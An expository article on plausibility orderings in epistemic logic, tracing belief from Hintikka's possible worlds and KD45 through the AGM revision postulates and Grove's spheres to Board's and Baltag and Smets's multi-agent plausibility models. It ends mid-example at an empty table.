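# Belief as truth at the most plausible states: Grove-style plausibility orderings in multi-agent epistemic logic

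## Possible worlds, knowledge as a partition, and belief in KD45

In epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, a plausibility ordering is an agent's ranking of the ways things might be by how plausible they are. The agent believes whatever holds in all the most plausible cases. If it learns that none of those cases is actual, it believes whatever holds in all the most plausible cases that remain, so a single ranking determines both what the agent believes now and what it would believe after a surprise. The idea goes back to Adam Grove, who in 1988 pictured the ranking as nested spheres with the most plausible cases at the centre. Oliver Board (2004) and Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets (2008) later used it to build logics for several agents, in which each agent has a ranking and also has beliefs about what the others believe.

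Plausibility orderings refine possible-worlds semantics. Logicians began formulating laws for "knows" and "believes" around 1950, and Jaakko Hintikka gave the two words a systematic interpretation in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). On his account, an attitude such as knowledge divides possible worlds, the ways things might be, into those compatible with it and those that are not. The standard logic of knowledge, S5, and the standard logic of belief, KD45, both use this semantics, and a failure of KD45 motivates plausibility orderings.

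### States and accessibility

A state, or possible world, is one complete way things might be. A modeller picks the few basic facts that matter and decides whether each is true or false at every state. For example, suppose a drawer contains one coin, and let p stand for "the coin lies heads up". Two states are enough. At s, p is true, and at t, the coin lies tails up, so p is false. Suppose s is the actual state.

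On this approach, a proposition is the set of states at which it is true. So p is {s}, not-p is {t}, "p or not-p" is {s, t}, and a contradiction is the empty set. One proposition entails another when the first is a subset of the second.

An accessibility relation R represents what an agent knows. To write sRt is to say that t is compatible with everything the agent knows at s. Ann stands in front of the closed drawer, and nothing she has seen separates heads from tails, so both states are accessible to her from s and both are accessible from t. Knowledge is then truth at all accessible states:

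Kφ is true at s if and only if φ is true at every state t such that sRt.

Ann does not know p, because p is false at t and t is accessible. She does not know not-p either, because it is false at s. She does know "p or not-p", and she knows that she does not know p, since both statements are true at s and t. When she opens the drawer and sees heads, t stops being accessible from s, and she knows p. An agent knows more as states stop being accessible.

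When there are several agents, each has its own relation, and two states can agree on every basic fact but differ in what an agent knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives an example with three states, where p is true at the first two and false at the third. Agent b cannot tell the first from the second, and agent a cannot tell the second from the third. At the first state both agents know p, but b does not know that a knows p, because b cannot rule out the second state, where a does not know p. Merging the two p-states would destroy a's knowledge of p, so they must stay separate.

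The clause for K does not specify what makes a state accessible. Pacuit (2012), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic I*, separates a neutral reading, on which sRt means only that everything the agent knows at s is true at t, from readings that define knowledge through something more basic. David Lewis, for example, counted t as accessible from s when the agent has the same experiences and memories in both. In computer science, a state can be a moment in one run of a distributed program, and t is accessible from s for a processor if its local variables have the same values in both. In a model of poker, one deal of the cards is accessible from another for a player who holds the same hand in both.

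### Knowledge as a partition

Under Lewis's reading, and in the examples of the processor and the poker hand, accessibility is sameness in some respect. It is therefore reflexive (every state is accessible from itself), symmetric (if t is accessible from s, then s is accessible from t) and transitive (if t is accessible from s and u from t, then u is accessible from s). A relation with all three properties is an equivalence relation, and it divides the set of states into the agent's information cells, with every state in exactly one cell. An agent knows φ at a state when φ holds throughout the cell that contains the state. Ann has one cell, {s, t}, before she opens the drawer and two cells, {s} and {t}, afterwards.

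Economists tend to work with the cells directly. They call propositions "events" and treat knowledge as an operation that turns one event into another. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) proved the classic result about knowledge in this tradition, that two people with the same prior probabilities cannot have different posterior probabilities for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

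Logicians more often describe the same notion by its axioms. The logic S5 adds three axioms to the laws that hold for any accessibility relation. Each of the three holds under every assignment of basic facts to states if and only if R meets a corresponding condition.

The truth axiom, Kφ → φ, corresponds to reflexivity of the accessibility relation. If s is accessible from itself, then whatever holds at all states accessible from s also holds at s. If s is not accessible from itself, then a φ that is true everywhere except at s is known at s even though it is false there.

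Positive introspection, Kφ → KKφ, is the principle that an agent who knows something knows that it knows it. It corresponds to transitivity of the accessibility relation. Suppose t is accessible from s and u from t, but u is not accessible from s, and let φ fail only at u. Then the agent knows φ at s but not at t, because u is accessible from t. Since t is accessible from s, the agent at s does not know that it knows φ.

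Negative introspection, ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ, is the principle that an agent who does not know something knows that it does not. It corresponds to the Euclidean condition, by which any two states accessible from s are accessible from each other. Suppose the condition fails, so that t and u are both accessible from s but u is not accessible from t, and let φ be false only at u. Then the agent does not know φ at s. But it knows φ at t, which is accessible from s, so at s it does not know that it does not know φ.

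A relation that is reflexive and Euclidean is an equivalence relation, so truth and negative introspection are enough to produce the partition. Suppose sRt. Since sRs, the Euclidean condition gives tRs, so R is symmetric. Now suppose sRt and tRu. By symmetry tRs, and the Euclidean condition at t gives sRu, so R is transitive. Positive introspection is therefore derivable in S5, though many presentations list it because it is interesting in its own right. Hintikka accepted positive introspection and the truth axiom but not negative introspection. Aucher argues in *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief* (2014) that negative introspection fails for agents with mistaken beliefs.

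### Belief in KD45

Belief has its own accessibility relation but the same truth clause as knowledge, so Bφ is true at s when φ is true at every state accessible from s by that relation. Because people believe falsehoods, the truth axiom does not hold for belief, and the relation need not be reflexive.

Logicians usually replace it with the much weaker requirement that an agent's beliefs be consistent. This is written ¬B⊥, where ⊥ stands for any contradiction, and it corresponds to a condition called seriality: from every state, at least one state is accessible. Seriality is needed because if no state is accessible from s, then every φ is vacuously true at all accessible states, and the agent at s would believe every proposition, including contradictions.

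Belief keeps both positive and negative introspection. An agent that believes φ believes that it believes φ, and an agent that does not believe φ believes that it does not believe φ. As before, positive introspection corresponds to transitivity and negative introspection to the Euclidean condition. In the name KD45, K stands for a distribution law that holds on every model, D for consistency, and 4 and 5 for positive and negative introspection.

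| Axiom | Formula | Condition on R | S5 knowledge | KD45 belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (T) | Kφ → φ | reflexive | yes | no |
| Consistency (D) | ¬B⊥ | serial | yes, since T implies it | yes |
| Positive introspection (4) | Kφ → KKφ; Bφ → BBφ | transitive | yes | yes |
| Negative introspection (5) | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ; ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | Euclidean | yes | yes |

Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*, give the standard soundness and completeness theorem for these axioms. Together with the propositional tautologies, the distribution law and two rules of inference, the S5 axioms prove exactly the formulas that are true at every state of every model whose relations are equivalence relations. The KD45 axioms do the same for models whose relations are serial, transitive and Euclidean.

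In the drawer example, suppose that Ann has not opened the drawer, but her brother has told her the coin lies tails up and she believes him. Her belief relation now has only two arrows, from s to t and from t to t. It is serial, since an arrow leaves each state, and it is transitive and Euclidean. It is not reflexive, because s is not accessible from itself. At s, the actual state, Ann wrongly believes not-p. She does not know not-p, since her information cell is still {s, t}.

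Let S be the set of states accessible from s in a KD45 model. Seriality makes S non-empty. If t is any member of S, then by transitivity everything accessible from t is in S, and by the Euclidean condition everything in S is accessible from t. So the agent has the same beliefs at every state in S as at s. Each member of S is also accessible from itself, so a KD45 agent always believes that its own beliefs are true, even when they are not. On the usual assumption that an agent believes whatever it knows, S lies inside the information cell. The agent therefore believes exactly what is true throughout some non-empty part of its cell, and that part may not contain the actual state. Ann's cell is {s, t}, and the part that determines her beliefs is {t}.

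In both logics, if the accessible states all lie inside the set P, and P lies inside Q, then they all lie inside Q. An agent therefore knows every logical consequence of what it knows, believes every consequence of what it believes, and knows and believes every tautology. This strong idealisation is called logical omniscience. Pacuit points out that it holds on all models, whatever the properties of the relation, so no choice among the axioms in the table removes it. Hintikka noted in 1962 that someone who knows that p "may fail to see that p entails q". The problem also arises in applications such as computer security. In Aucher's example, an analyst may want to ask whether an adversary with limited computing power can factor a large number, but an adversary who knows every consequence of what it knows already knows the factors. The ordering account, whose notion of belief also obeys KD45,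 inherits this idealisation because it too defines belief as truth throughout a set of states.

### Learning a surprising truth

The usual way to model learning is to delete states. When an agent learns P from a source that is certainly right, the modeller removes every state at which P is false and leaves the remaining states and the relations between them unchanged. Van Benthem (2004), in *Dynamic logic for belief revision*, calls such information hard.

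The method works for S5 knowledge. If Ann has no opinion about the coin and somebody truthfully tells her that it lies heads up, t disappears and her cell shrinks from {s, t} to {s}, so she knows p. Her cell can never become empty, because true information never eliminates the actual state, and that state remains accessible from itself since R is reflexive.

Now suppose Ann believes her brother, and somebody truthfully tells her that the coin lies heads up. The modeller deletes t as before, but t was the only state accessible from s, so s is left with no arrow leaving it. Every proposition is now true at all of Ann's accessible states, because there are none. She believes p, as she should, but she also believes not-p and every other proposition. Van Benthem uses this two-state model to show the defect, and asks only that Ann come to know and believe p.

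The coin example is an instance of a general law stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016). If an agent believes a basic fact p, then after a truthful announcement that p is false, it believes every sentence. Demey, in *Some Remarks on the Model Theory of Epistemic Plausibility Models*, remarks that such an agent must "go insane and start believing everything".

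Reflexivity, transitivity and the Euclidean condition constrain only the states already in a model, so deleting states cannot violate them. Seriality requires every state to have an accessible state, and deletion can remove the only one. Van Eijck uses this difference to explain why updating an S5 model always gives an S5 model, while updating a KD45 model may give a model that is not KD45.

The other is to ask what an agent believes after learning something. When P and φ are plain facts about the world, van Benthem's law for belief under deletion says that after truthfully learning P, the agent believes φ if and only if it believed beforehand that either P is false or φ is true. This is sensible enough for an agent with an open mind about P. But an agent that believed P to be false already believed "either P is false or φ is true" for every φ, so after learning P it believes every φ. Deletion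 determines the agent's response to news from its present beliefs alone, and these give no useful guidance about a proposition the agent already rejects.

One solution, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to allow an announcement only if it is true and every agent already considers it possible. Such announcements preserve seriality as long as the relation is also Euclidean, so belief remains KD45. But then no agent in the model ever learns that they were wrong. This makes the restriction too strong for a theory of belief, since being able to correct mistaken beliefs is a large part of being rational.

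Another escape is to let the agent fall back on its knowledge, so that when the states it believed in have all gone, it treats every state left in its information cell as accessible. With two states this gives the right answer, because only s is left and Ann believes p. We can add a third state, u, at which the drawer is empty because someone has taken the coin. Ann still believes that the coin lies tails up, so her belief relation leads from all three states to t alone. Then she learns, truthfully, that the drawer does not hold a coin lying tails up. Both s and u remain, and if she treats them alike she no longer believes that there is a coin in the drawer. Most people in her place would conclude that the coin lies heads up, but someone who had noticed a thief in the house might conclude that it was gone. Before the news, both kinds of people have the same KD45 relation, which does not distinguish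 s from u. To represent the difference between these people, a model has to include, for each agent, an order of preference among the states the agent does not currently believe possible.

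## Grove's spheres and the postulates for revising beliefs

An agent that learns it was wrong needs a way to choose among the states it had set aside. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson wrote down rules that any rational choice of new beliefs should obey. These rules, called the AGM postulates after their authors' initials, don't mention states. Three years later Grove proved that an agent obeys them exactly when it chooses its new beliefs by ranking the states.

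### The AGM postulates

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson represent an agent's beliefs by a belief set T, a set of sentences that contains all its logical consequences. This again assumes logical omniscience. The philosopher Isaac Levi defends the assumption by reading T as the beliefs an agent is committed to, which may go beyond those it actually holds.

A sentence φ can be added to T in two ways. Expansion, written T+φ, adds φ and whatever follows from T and φ together, and removes nothing. Revision, written T∗φ, also removes old beliefs where they conflict with φ. The postulates constrain revision. Peppas and Williams (1995) number them as follows in *Constructive Modelings for Theory Change*.

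| | Name | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closure | T∗φ is a belief set | The agent still believes the consequences of its beliefs |
| 2 | Success | φ ∈ T∗φ | The agent accepts the news |
| 3 | Inclusion | T∗φ ⊆ T+φ | The agent adds nothing beyond what its old beliefs and the news entail |
| 4 | Vacuity | If ¬φ ∉ T, then T+φ ⊆ T∗φ | The agent gives up nothing when the news does not conflict with its beliefs |
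| 5 | Consistency | T∗φ is inconsistent if and only if φ is a contradiction | Only contradictory news leads to contradictory beliefs |
| 6 | Extensionality | If φ and χ are logically equivalent, then T∗φ = T∗χ | The wording of the news makes no difference |
| 7 | Superexpansion | T∗(φ∧ψ) ⊆ (T∗φ)+ψ | Learning φ and ψ together supports no more than revising by φ and then adding ψ |
| 8 | Subexpansion | If ¬ψ ∉ T∗φ, then (T∗φ)+ψ ⊆ T∗(φ∧ψ) | It supports no less either, if ψ is compatible with the beliefs revised by φ |

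Postulates 3 and 4 together make T∗φ equal to T+φ whenever φ is compatible with T. Revision then gives the same beliefs as deleting states, and the two differ only when the agent believed φ to be false. In that case T+φ contains every sentence, so postulate 3 is trivial and postulate 4 does not apply, while postulate 5 requires the agent to give up some beliefs. Postulates 7 and 8 extend the compatible case to an agent that has already revised once. If ψ is compatible with T∗φ, then T∗(φ∧ψ) is T∗φ expanded by ψ.

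Success is the most controversial of the first six postulates, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, because an agent may find some statements so implausible that nothing could make it believe them. Booth and Varzinczak (2026), in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, give the example of someone who hears that their five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles. They may set the report aside at first and accept it only after learning that the king visited a local school that day. The objection has little force if, as Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald (2021) assume in *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically*, the theory covers only news that the agent already treats as correct beyond doubt.

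The postulates do not determine a unique revision. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy (p) and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it (q). Abe's basic beliefs are p and q, while Bob's are p and "Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it". Each pair entails the other, so Abe and Bob have the same belief set. Both then learn that p is false. Abe still believes q, but Bob concludes that Ms Smith will vote against the subsidy. Both responses are compatible with all eight postulates, so revision must depend on more than the belief set.

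### Spheres of states

What Abe and Bob have in addition to their beliefs is a system of spheres, which Grove (1988), in *Two modellings for theory change*, defined on a set of states. For Grove a state is a maximal consistent set of sentences, meaning a consistent set that becomes inconsistent if one adds any further sentence. Write ⟦φ⟧ for the set of states at which φ is true, and ⟦T⟧ for the set of states at which everything in T is true. A system of spheres centred on ⟦T⟧ is a collection of sets of states, the spheres, that meets four conditions:

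1. Of any two spheres, one contains the other.
2. ⟦T⟧ is a sphere, and every sphere contains it.
3. The set of all states is a sphere.
4. If any sphere contains a φ-state, then there is a smallest sphere that contains a φ-state.

The fourth condition holds automatically when there are finitely many states. With infinitely many, there could be an endless series of smaller and smaller spheres, all containing φ-states, and then no φ-states would be closest to the centre.

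Let C(φ) be the smallest sphere that contains a φ-state, and let f(φ) = ⟦φ⟧ ∩ C(φ) be the set of φ-states in that sphere. Grove defines T∗φ as the set of sentences true at every state in f(φ). When φ is compatible with the agent's beliefs, C(φ) is the centre, and the agent discards the states in ⟦T⟧ where φ is false. When φ is consistent but incompatible with those beliefs, the agent moves outwards to the first sphere that contains a φ-state. If φ is a contradiction, it is true at no state, and T∗φ contains every sentence.

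Two atomic sentences give four states, pq, p¬q, ¬pq and ¬p¬q. One natural way to draw spheres for Abe and Bob is to count how many of each person's basic beliefs fail at each state. None of their beliefs fail at pq. At ¬pq, p is false and Ms Smith breaks with her party, so one of Abe's beliefs fails and both of Bob's do.

| | Abe | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sphere | pq | pq |
| Added by the second sphere | p¬q, ¬pq | p¬q, ¬p¬q |
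| Added by the third sphere | ¬p¬q | ¬pq |

Now both revise by ¬p. The ¬p-states are ¬pq and ¬p¬q, and neither is in the smallest sphere. Abe's second sphere contains ¬pq but not ¬p¬q, so f(¬p) is {¬pq}, and he believes the party will oppose the subsidy and Ms Smith will vote for it. Bob's second sphere contains ¬p¬q but not ¬pq, so he believes both will oppose it.

Abe's spheres also illustrate postulates 7 and 8. Suppose he learns only that p and q are not both true. His second sphere contains two states that fit, p¬q and ¬pq, so he believes that exactly one of p and q is true. This belief is compatible with ¬p, and adding ¬p leaves only ¬pq. Learning ¬(p ∧ q) and ¬p together is equivalent to learning ¬p, which, as we saw, also leads him to ¬pq.

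### Lewis's spheres

David Lewis had used very similar spheres in *Counterfactuals* (1973) to analyse sentences of the form "if φ had been the case, ψ would have been the case". His spheres surround a single state w, and each contains the states that resemble w to at least a given degree. Assuming there is a smallest sphere around w that contains φ-states, the conditional is true at w if ψ holds at all the φ-states in that sphere. For a claim about the actual world, w is the actual state.

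Grove's spheres surround the set of states compatible with what an agent believes, and the actual state may lie far from that centre. Suppose the party opposes the subsidy but Ms Smith votes for it anyway, so that ¬pq is actual. Bob began with a false belief in p and a true belief in q. When he learns that p is false, he also gives up q and comes to believe ¬q. This cannot happen with Lewis's spheres, which are centred on the actual state. If φ is true there, the smallest sphere that contains a φ-state contains only the actual state, so "if φ had been the case, ψ would have been the case" is true only if ψ is.

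Segerberg (2007), in *Fallbacks and push-ons*, considers similarity to a given world a poor interpretation of the spheres for a theory of belief change. He prefers the reading of Lindström and Rabinowicz (1991), in *Epistemic Entrenchment with Incomparabilities and Relational Belief Revision*, who treat each sphere as a "fallback" theory, weaker than the agent's present one, to which the agent can retreat when new information contradicts its beliefs. A larger sphere leaves more states open and so represents a weaker theory. To revise by φ, the agent retreats to the strongest fallback compatible with φ and adds φ to it.

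Spheres around single states are used in the study of belief to model learning that the world has changed. Suppose an agent knows that there is either a book or a magazine on the table, but not both. If it then learns that there is a book, it should conclude that there is no magazine. If it learns instead that somebody has since put a book on the table, it should not conclude this, because the magazine may still be there. Following Katsuno and Mendelzon, logicians call the second kind of change an update. Peppas and Williams model it by giving each state that the agent considers possible its own spheres, as Lewis did. The state with only a book stays as it is, and the state with only a magazine is replaced by the nearest state with a book, which has both a book and a magazine. The agent then believes what holds in both resulting states.

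### From spheres to a ranking

A system of spheres determines a plausibility ordering in which s ≤ t when every sphere that contains t also contains s. This relation is transitive, and because the spheres are nested, any two states are comparable (s ≤ t or t ≤ s), so it is a total preorder. It allows ties, as between p¬q and ¬pq for Abe. If T is consistent, the most plausible states are exactly those in ⟦T⟧, since they belong to every sphere.

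In the other direction, a total preorder determines spheres. Each state t gives the sphere of states at least as plausible as t. With finitely many states and a consistent T, going from spheres to the ranking and back returns the original spheres. With infinitely many states, two different systems of spheres can yield the same ranking, but they always give the same revisions, because f(φ) is the set of most plausible φ-states. To see this, suppose s is in f(φ) and t is any φ-state. Every sphere containing t includes C(φ), because t is a φ-state, and therefore contains s, so s ≤ t. Conversely, suppose s is a most plausible φ-state and t is in f(φ). Then s ≤ t, and C(φ) contains t, so it also contains s. Hence s is in f(φ).

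Grove's fourth condition becomes the requirement that every consistent sentence has a most plausible state at which it is true. *Belief Revision I* (Huber 2013) requires the ordering to be well-founded, which is stronger: every non-empty set of states must have a most plausible member, even if no sentence defines the set. With infinitely many atomic sentences, some revision functions satisfy all eight postulates but correspond to no well-founded ordering, so the general theorem needs the weaker condition.

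The ranking also determines how firmly the agent holds each belief. One belief is more entrenched than another if the most plausible states where it is false are further out. For Abe, p and q are each false somewhere in the second sphere, but "p or q" is false only once we reach the third, so he would give up either of the first two beliefs more readily.

Totality is a substantial assumption, because an agent may have no view about which of two states is more plausible. Lindström and Rabinowicz drop the corresponding assumption about entrenchment. Their fallbacks then need not be nested, so there can be several strongest fallbacks compatible with the new information, and several equally reasonable revisions.

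Booth and Varzinczak keep every pair of states comparable but give up transitivity. They assign each state an interval of numbers, with lower numbers more plausible, and count one state as at least as plausible as another unless its interval lies wholly above the other's. In their example the intervals are 0 to 1 for pq, 1 to 1 for ¬pq, 0 to 3 for ¬p¬q and 2 to 3 for p¬q. The agent begins by believing "if p then q", since each of the first three states is at least as plausible as every other state. It then learns ¬q, which is compatible with that belief, so by postulate 4 it should conclude ¬p. But the intervals of ¬p¬q and p¬q overlap, so both states remain and the agent reaches no conclusion about p.

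### The representation theorem

Grove's theorem has two halves. Call any operation that satisfies postulates 1 to 8 a revision function, and let T be a belief set.

- For every system of spheres centred on ⟦T⟧, there is a revision function ∗ such that, for every sentence φ, T∗φ is the set of sentences true throughout f(φ), or the set of all sentences if φ is a contradiction.
- For every revision function ∗, there is a system of spheres centred on ⟦T⟧ from which the same rule yields T∗φ for every sentence φ.

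To prove the first half, one checks the postulates. Closure, Success and Extensionality follow directly from the rule. Consistency holds because a consistent φ is true at some state and the set of all states is a sphere, so f(φ) is not empty. If φ is compatible with T, then f(φ) is ⟦T⟧ ∩ ⟦φ⟧, which gives Inclusion and Vacuity. If φ is incompatible with T, Inclusion holds trivially and Vacuity does not apply.

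For postulates 7 and 8, suppose ψ is true at some state in f(φ). Then C(φ) contains a state where φ and ψ are both true, and no smaller sphere contains any φ-state. So C(φ∧ψ) = C(φ), and f(φ∧ψ) is the part of f(φ) where ψ is true. The sentences true throughout that part are exactly those that follow from T∗φ together with ψ, so T∗(φ∧ψ) = (T∗φ)+ψ. If ψ is false throughout f(φ), then (T∗φ)+ψ contains every sentence, so postulate 7 holds trivially and postulate 8 does not apply.

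The second half is easiest to see when there are finitely many atomic sentences, because then every set of states has a sentence that is true at exactly those states. A revision leaves a state open if all the new beliefs are true there. Let s ≤ t mean that revising by "the actual state is s or t" leaves s open. By postulates 2 and 5, this revision leaves at least one of the two open, so any two states are comparable.

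For transitivity, suppose that s ≤ t and t ≤ u, and revise by the sentence true at exactly s, t and u. By postulates 6, 7 and 8, if this revision leaves open at least one member of a pair of these states, then revising by the pair leaves open the same members. So if the triple revision leaves t open, it also leaves s open, because otherwise revising by s and t would leave only t open, contradicting s ≤ t. Similarly, if it leaves u open, it leaves t open. Since it leaves at least one of the three open, it leaves s open. Revising by s and u therefore also leaves s open, so s ≤ u. Similar reasoning with any consistent φ in place of the triple shows that revising by φ leaves open exactly the most plausible φ-states.

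Grove's own proof covers infinite languages, where there may be no sentence true at exactly two given states. He counts a set X of states as a sphere if some revision of T leaves open each state in X and if, whenever X contains a φ-state, X also contains every state that the revision by φ leaves open. He then adds the set of all states as a sphere. The smallest sphere that contains a φ-state consists of the states left open by at least one revision of T by φ or by a consequence of φ.

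The theorem depends on what the language can express. Falakh and colleagues point out that in propositional Horn logic, a restricted language without free use of "or", some operations satisfy the postulates even though no transitive ranking generates them. They prove that this cannot happen in any logic that allows the disjunction of sentences.

### The error in Grove's proof

In 1996, Graham Priest, Timothy Surendonk and Koji Tanaka reported a mistake in the first half of Grove's proof. *On an Error in Grove's Proof* (Priest and Tanaka 1997) gives a short account of it. In checking postulate 7, Grove replaced f(φ) by ⟦T∗φ⟧, the set of all states at which everything in T∗φ is true, but ⟦T∗φ⟧ can be larger than f(φ). The check of postulate 8 has a similar problem.

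Their counterexample is the set X of all states except one. With infinitely many atomic sentences, no sentence is false at exactly one state, because a sentence mentions only finitely many atoms and the others can vary freely. So the only sentences true throughout X are the tautologies, which are also true at the state left out. With two atoms the problem does not arise, since a sentence such as "p or q" is false only at ¬p¬q.

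The classical theorem still holds. Grove suggested in correspondence that the proof can be repaired by keeping f(φ) in place throughout the argument, as in the sketch above. This requires that the sentences true throughout the ψ-part of a set of states be exactly those that follow from ψ and the sentences true throughout the whole set. Grove had stated this without proof, but it is easy to prove. If χ is true throughout the ψ-part, then "if ψ then χ" is true throughout the whole set, and χ follows from this and ψ. The converse is just as direct. Peppas and Williams had already published a proof of the theorem in 1995 that avoids the faulty step.

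The repair relies on modus ponens for the ordinary "if". That rule fails in some non-classical logics, including standard paraconsistent ones. For these logics, Priest and Tanaka offer a second repair, requiring every sphere to be the set of states at which some single sentence is true. Grove's original argument then works. They consider the restriction plausible for a finite agent, whose fallback theories should have finite descriptions.

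### What the spheres leave out

Grove's model has only one agent. The sentences in its belief set come from ordinary propositional logic and cannot mention belief, so the agent can revise its opinion about a vote but has no opinions about its own beliefs or anyone else's. *Revisable Justified Belief* (2015) notes that positive and negative introspection therefore have no counterpart among the AGM postulates, although a modal logic of conditional belief can express a version of the postulates.

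The theorem also takes the spheres as given, whereas later authors have derived them from, for example, probabilities. It supplies a system of spheres for each belief set, but does not connect the system around T to the one around T∗φ. After learning that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe believes that Ms Smith will vote for it, and his new smallest sphere is {¬pq}. Suppose he then learns that she will vote against it. He might conclude that both she and the party are opposed, or decide that the first report was wrong and go back to believing that the party is in favour. The choice depends on whether his new spheres place ¬p¬q or p¬q closer to the centre, and the postulates allow either. As Huber explains, the agent starts with a belief set and an ordering but ends with only a belief set, and so lacks the ordering it needs to revise a second time.

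## Belief as truth at the most plausible states

Grove's spheres represent one agent's beliefs about plain facts, such as votes and subsidies. In a game with several moves, each player must have beliefs at every point, including points she was sure the game would never reach, and many of those beliefs are about what the other players believe. To represent such beliefs, Board's *Dynamic Interactive Epistemology* (a 2002 working paper, published in 2004) gives each agent a ranking like Grove's at every state of a possible-worlds model.

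### An ordering at every state

Board calls his models belief revision structures. Each has a set of states and a record of which basic facts hold at each state. It also has an ordering for every agent at every state. For a given agent, s ≤ʷ t means that from the agent's point of view at w, s is at least as plausible as t. A state s is conceivable at w if s ≤ʷ t for some t. The agent has ruled out all other states altogether. A conceivable state is most plausible, or minimal, if it is at least as plausible as every conceivable state. The definition of belief is then:

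Bφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every most plausible state among those conceivable at w.

The most plausible states play the role that accessible states play in KD45, but the ordering also ranks the less plausible states. It therefore distinguishes the two kinds of people in the drawer example whom KD45 models identically. Both find tails most plausible, but they rank heads and theft in opposite orders.

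Board considers four conditions on the orderings.

| Condition | Requirement for every agent and every state w |
|---|---|
| R1 | Any two states conceivable at w are comparable, and ≤ʷ is transitive among them |
| R2 | ≤ʷ is well-founded: any set with a conceivable member has a most plausible conceivable member |
| R3 | At every state conceivable at w, the agent has the same ordering as at w |
| R4 | w is conceivable at w |

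R1 and R2 are part of his basic system. R3 and R4 are optional, and two-state examples show what goes wrong without them.

Suppose that s and t are both conceivable at both states, that the agent considers t more plausible than s when at s and s more plausible than t when at t, and that p is true only at t. These orderings satisfy every condition except R3. At s the agent believes p, because she considers t the most plausible state. But at t she believes not-p, so at s she also believes that she believes not-p. R3 excludes such agents by giving an agent full insight into her own mind, including how she would revise her beliefs. Board points out that R3 also makes her remember what she believed before she learned something new. He therefore thinks it unsuitable for some decision problems, such as the puzzle of the absent-minded driver, who cannot tell which of two exits he has reached.

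R4 keeps an agent's beliefs consistent when she learns a surprising truth. Without it, Ann might be able to conceive only of the state in which her coin lies tails up, and truthfully learning that it lies heads up would leave her believing everything, as it did under KD45. Under R4 the actual state is always conceivable, so a true φ holds at some conceivable state. By R2 there is then a most plausible state where φ holds, so the agent's new beliefs are consistent. R4 replaces the AGM postulate of Consistency, which requires consistent beliefs after any news that is not a contradiction. A model would need a state for every consistent sentence to satisfy that postulate, and Board does not want the supply of states to depend on the language used to describe them.

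### One ordering for each agent

When R1 to R4 all hold, a single relation can replace an agent's family of orderings. Let s ≤ t mean s ≤ᵗ t, so the agent compares the two states using the ordering at t.

By R4, w is conceivable at w. By R3, the agent has the same ordering, and therefore the same conceivable states, at every state conceivable at w. So any two sets of conceivable states that overlap are identical, and the sets form a partition. Within a cell, every state has the same ordering, and s ≤ t agrees with it. If s and t lie in different cells, s ≤ t is false, since s ≤ᵗ t would make s conceivable at t. The states conceivable at w are therefore exactly those comparable with w, and the most plausible among them are the same as before. The new relation drops only the comparisons between conceivable and inconceivable states, which the definition of belief does not use.

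The result matches the models in Stalnaker's *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996), which studies players who must reason about situations they know will never arise. Stalnaker writes his relation in the opposite direction. As Board describes it, the relation is reflexive and transitive, and any two states comparable with a third are comparable with each other. Stalnaker gave no formal language for these models. Board supplies one with operators for belief and conditional belief, and proves that a short list of axioms yields exactly the formulas true at every state of every structure that satisfies R1 to R4.

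### Plausibility models and information cells

*A Qualitative Theory of Dynamic Interactive Belief Revision*, by Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, starts from a single plausibility relation. It is the opening chapter of Bonanno, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008), *Logic and the Foundations of Game and Decision Theory (LOFT 7)*. For one agent, a plausibility model consists of a set of states, a record of the basic facts true at each state, and a relation ≤ on the states. This relation is a well-preorder, meaning that it is reflexive and transitive and that every non-empty set of states has a most plausible member.

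Baltag and Smets explain the ordering by imagining that an agent is told the actual state is either s or t, then asked whether she believes it is s. If she says yes, s is strictly more plausible than t, written s < t. If she would not settle on either state, the two are equally plausible. Her answer is yes or no, so the ordering does not measure how strongly she believes anything, although she may hold some beliefs more strongly than others.

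With one agent, a modeller can leave out the states that the agent knows are not actual. With two agents this is impossible, because Bob may consider possible a state that Alice has ruled out, and Alice may have beliefs about what Bob believes there. So the model must give each agent an information cell at each state, containing the states the agent cannot tell apart from it.

Baltag and Smets first give each agent two relations, indistinguishability (∼) and plausibility (≤), and then show that the second determines the first. If Alice can tell s from t, it makes no sense to ask which of them she finds more plausible. Told that the actual state is one of the two, she would know at once which it was. So states are comparable only if they are indistinguishable. In the other direction, any two states in one information cell must be comparable, because ≤ is a well-preorder on the cell and the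 set {s, t} has a most plausible member. Together these give:

s ∼ t if and only if s ≤ t or t ≤ s.

An agent's information cell at s is the set of states comparable with s under the agent's plausibility ordering ≤. A plausibility model for several agents needs only one such ordering per agent, which must be a well-preorder within each set of mutually comparable states. At s, the agent knows what is true at every state in the cell and believes what is true at the most plausible states in it. Restricting ≤ to the cell of each state w gives the agent's ordering at w in Board's structures, and these orderings satisfy R1 to R4.

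### The covered coin

In an example from Baltag and Smets, a referee puts a coin heads up on a table and covers it, so that neither Alice nor Bob can see which face is up. Both have noticed that he strongly prefers heads, so both believe that the coin lies heads up, and they know this about each other.

The model has two states, h for heads and t for tails, and h is actual. For both Alice and Bob, h < t, meaning that h is more plausible than t. Since the two states are comparable for each of them, each has the single cell {h, t}, in which h is the most plausible state. So both believe heads, but neither knows it, because t is also in the cell. Alice believes heads at both states, so Bob knows that she believes it, and she knows the same about him. If the referee had broken his habit and t were actual, they would have the same beliefs, but their belief in heads would be false.

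Next the referee shows the face of the coin to Bob. Alice sees him look but cannot see the coin, so her ordering does not change. In Bob's ordering, h and t are no longer comparable, so his cells are now {h} and {t}.

| | At h (actual) | At t |
|---|---|---|
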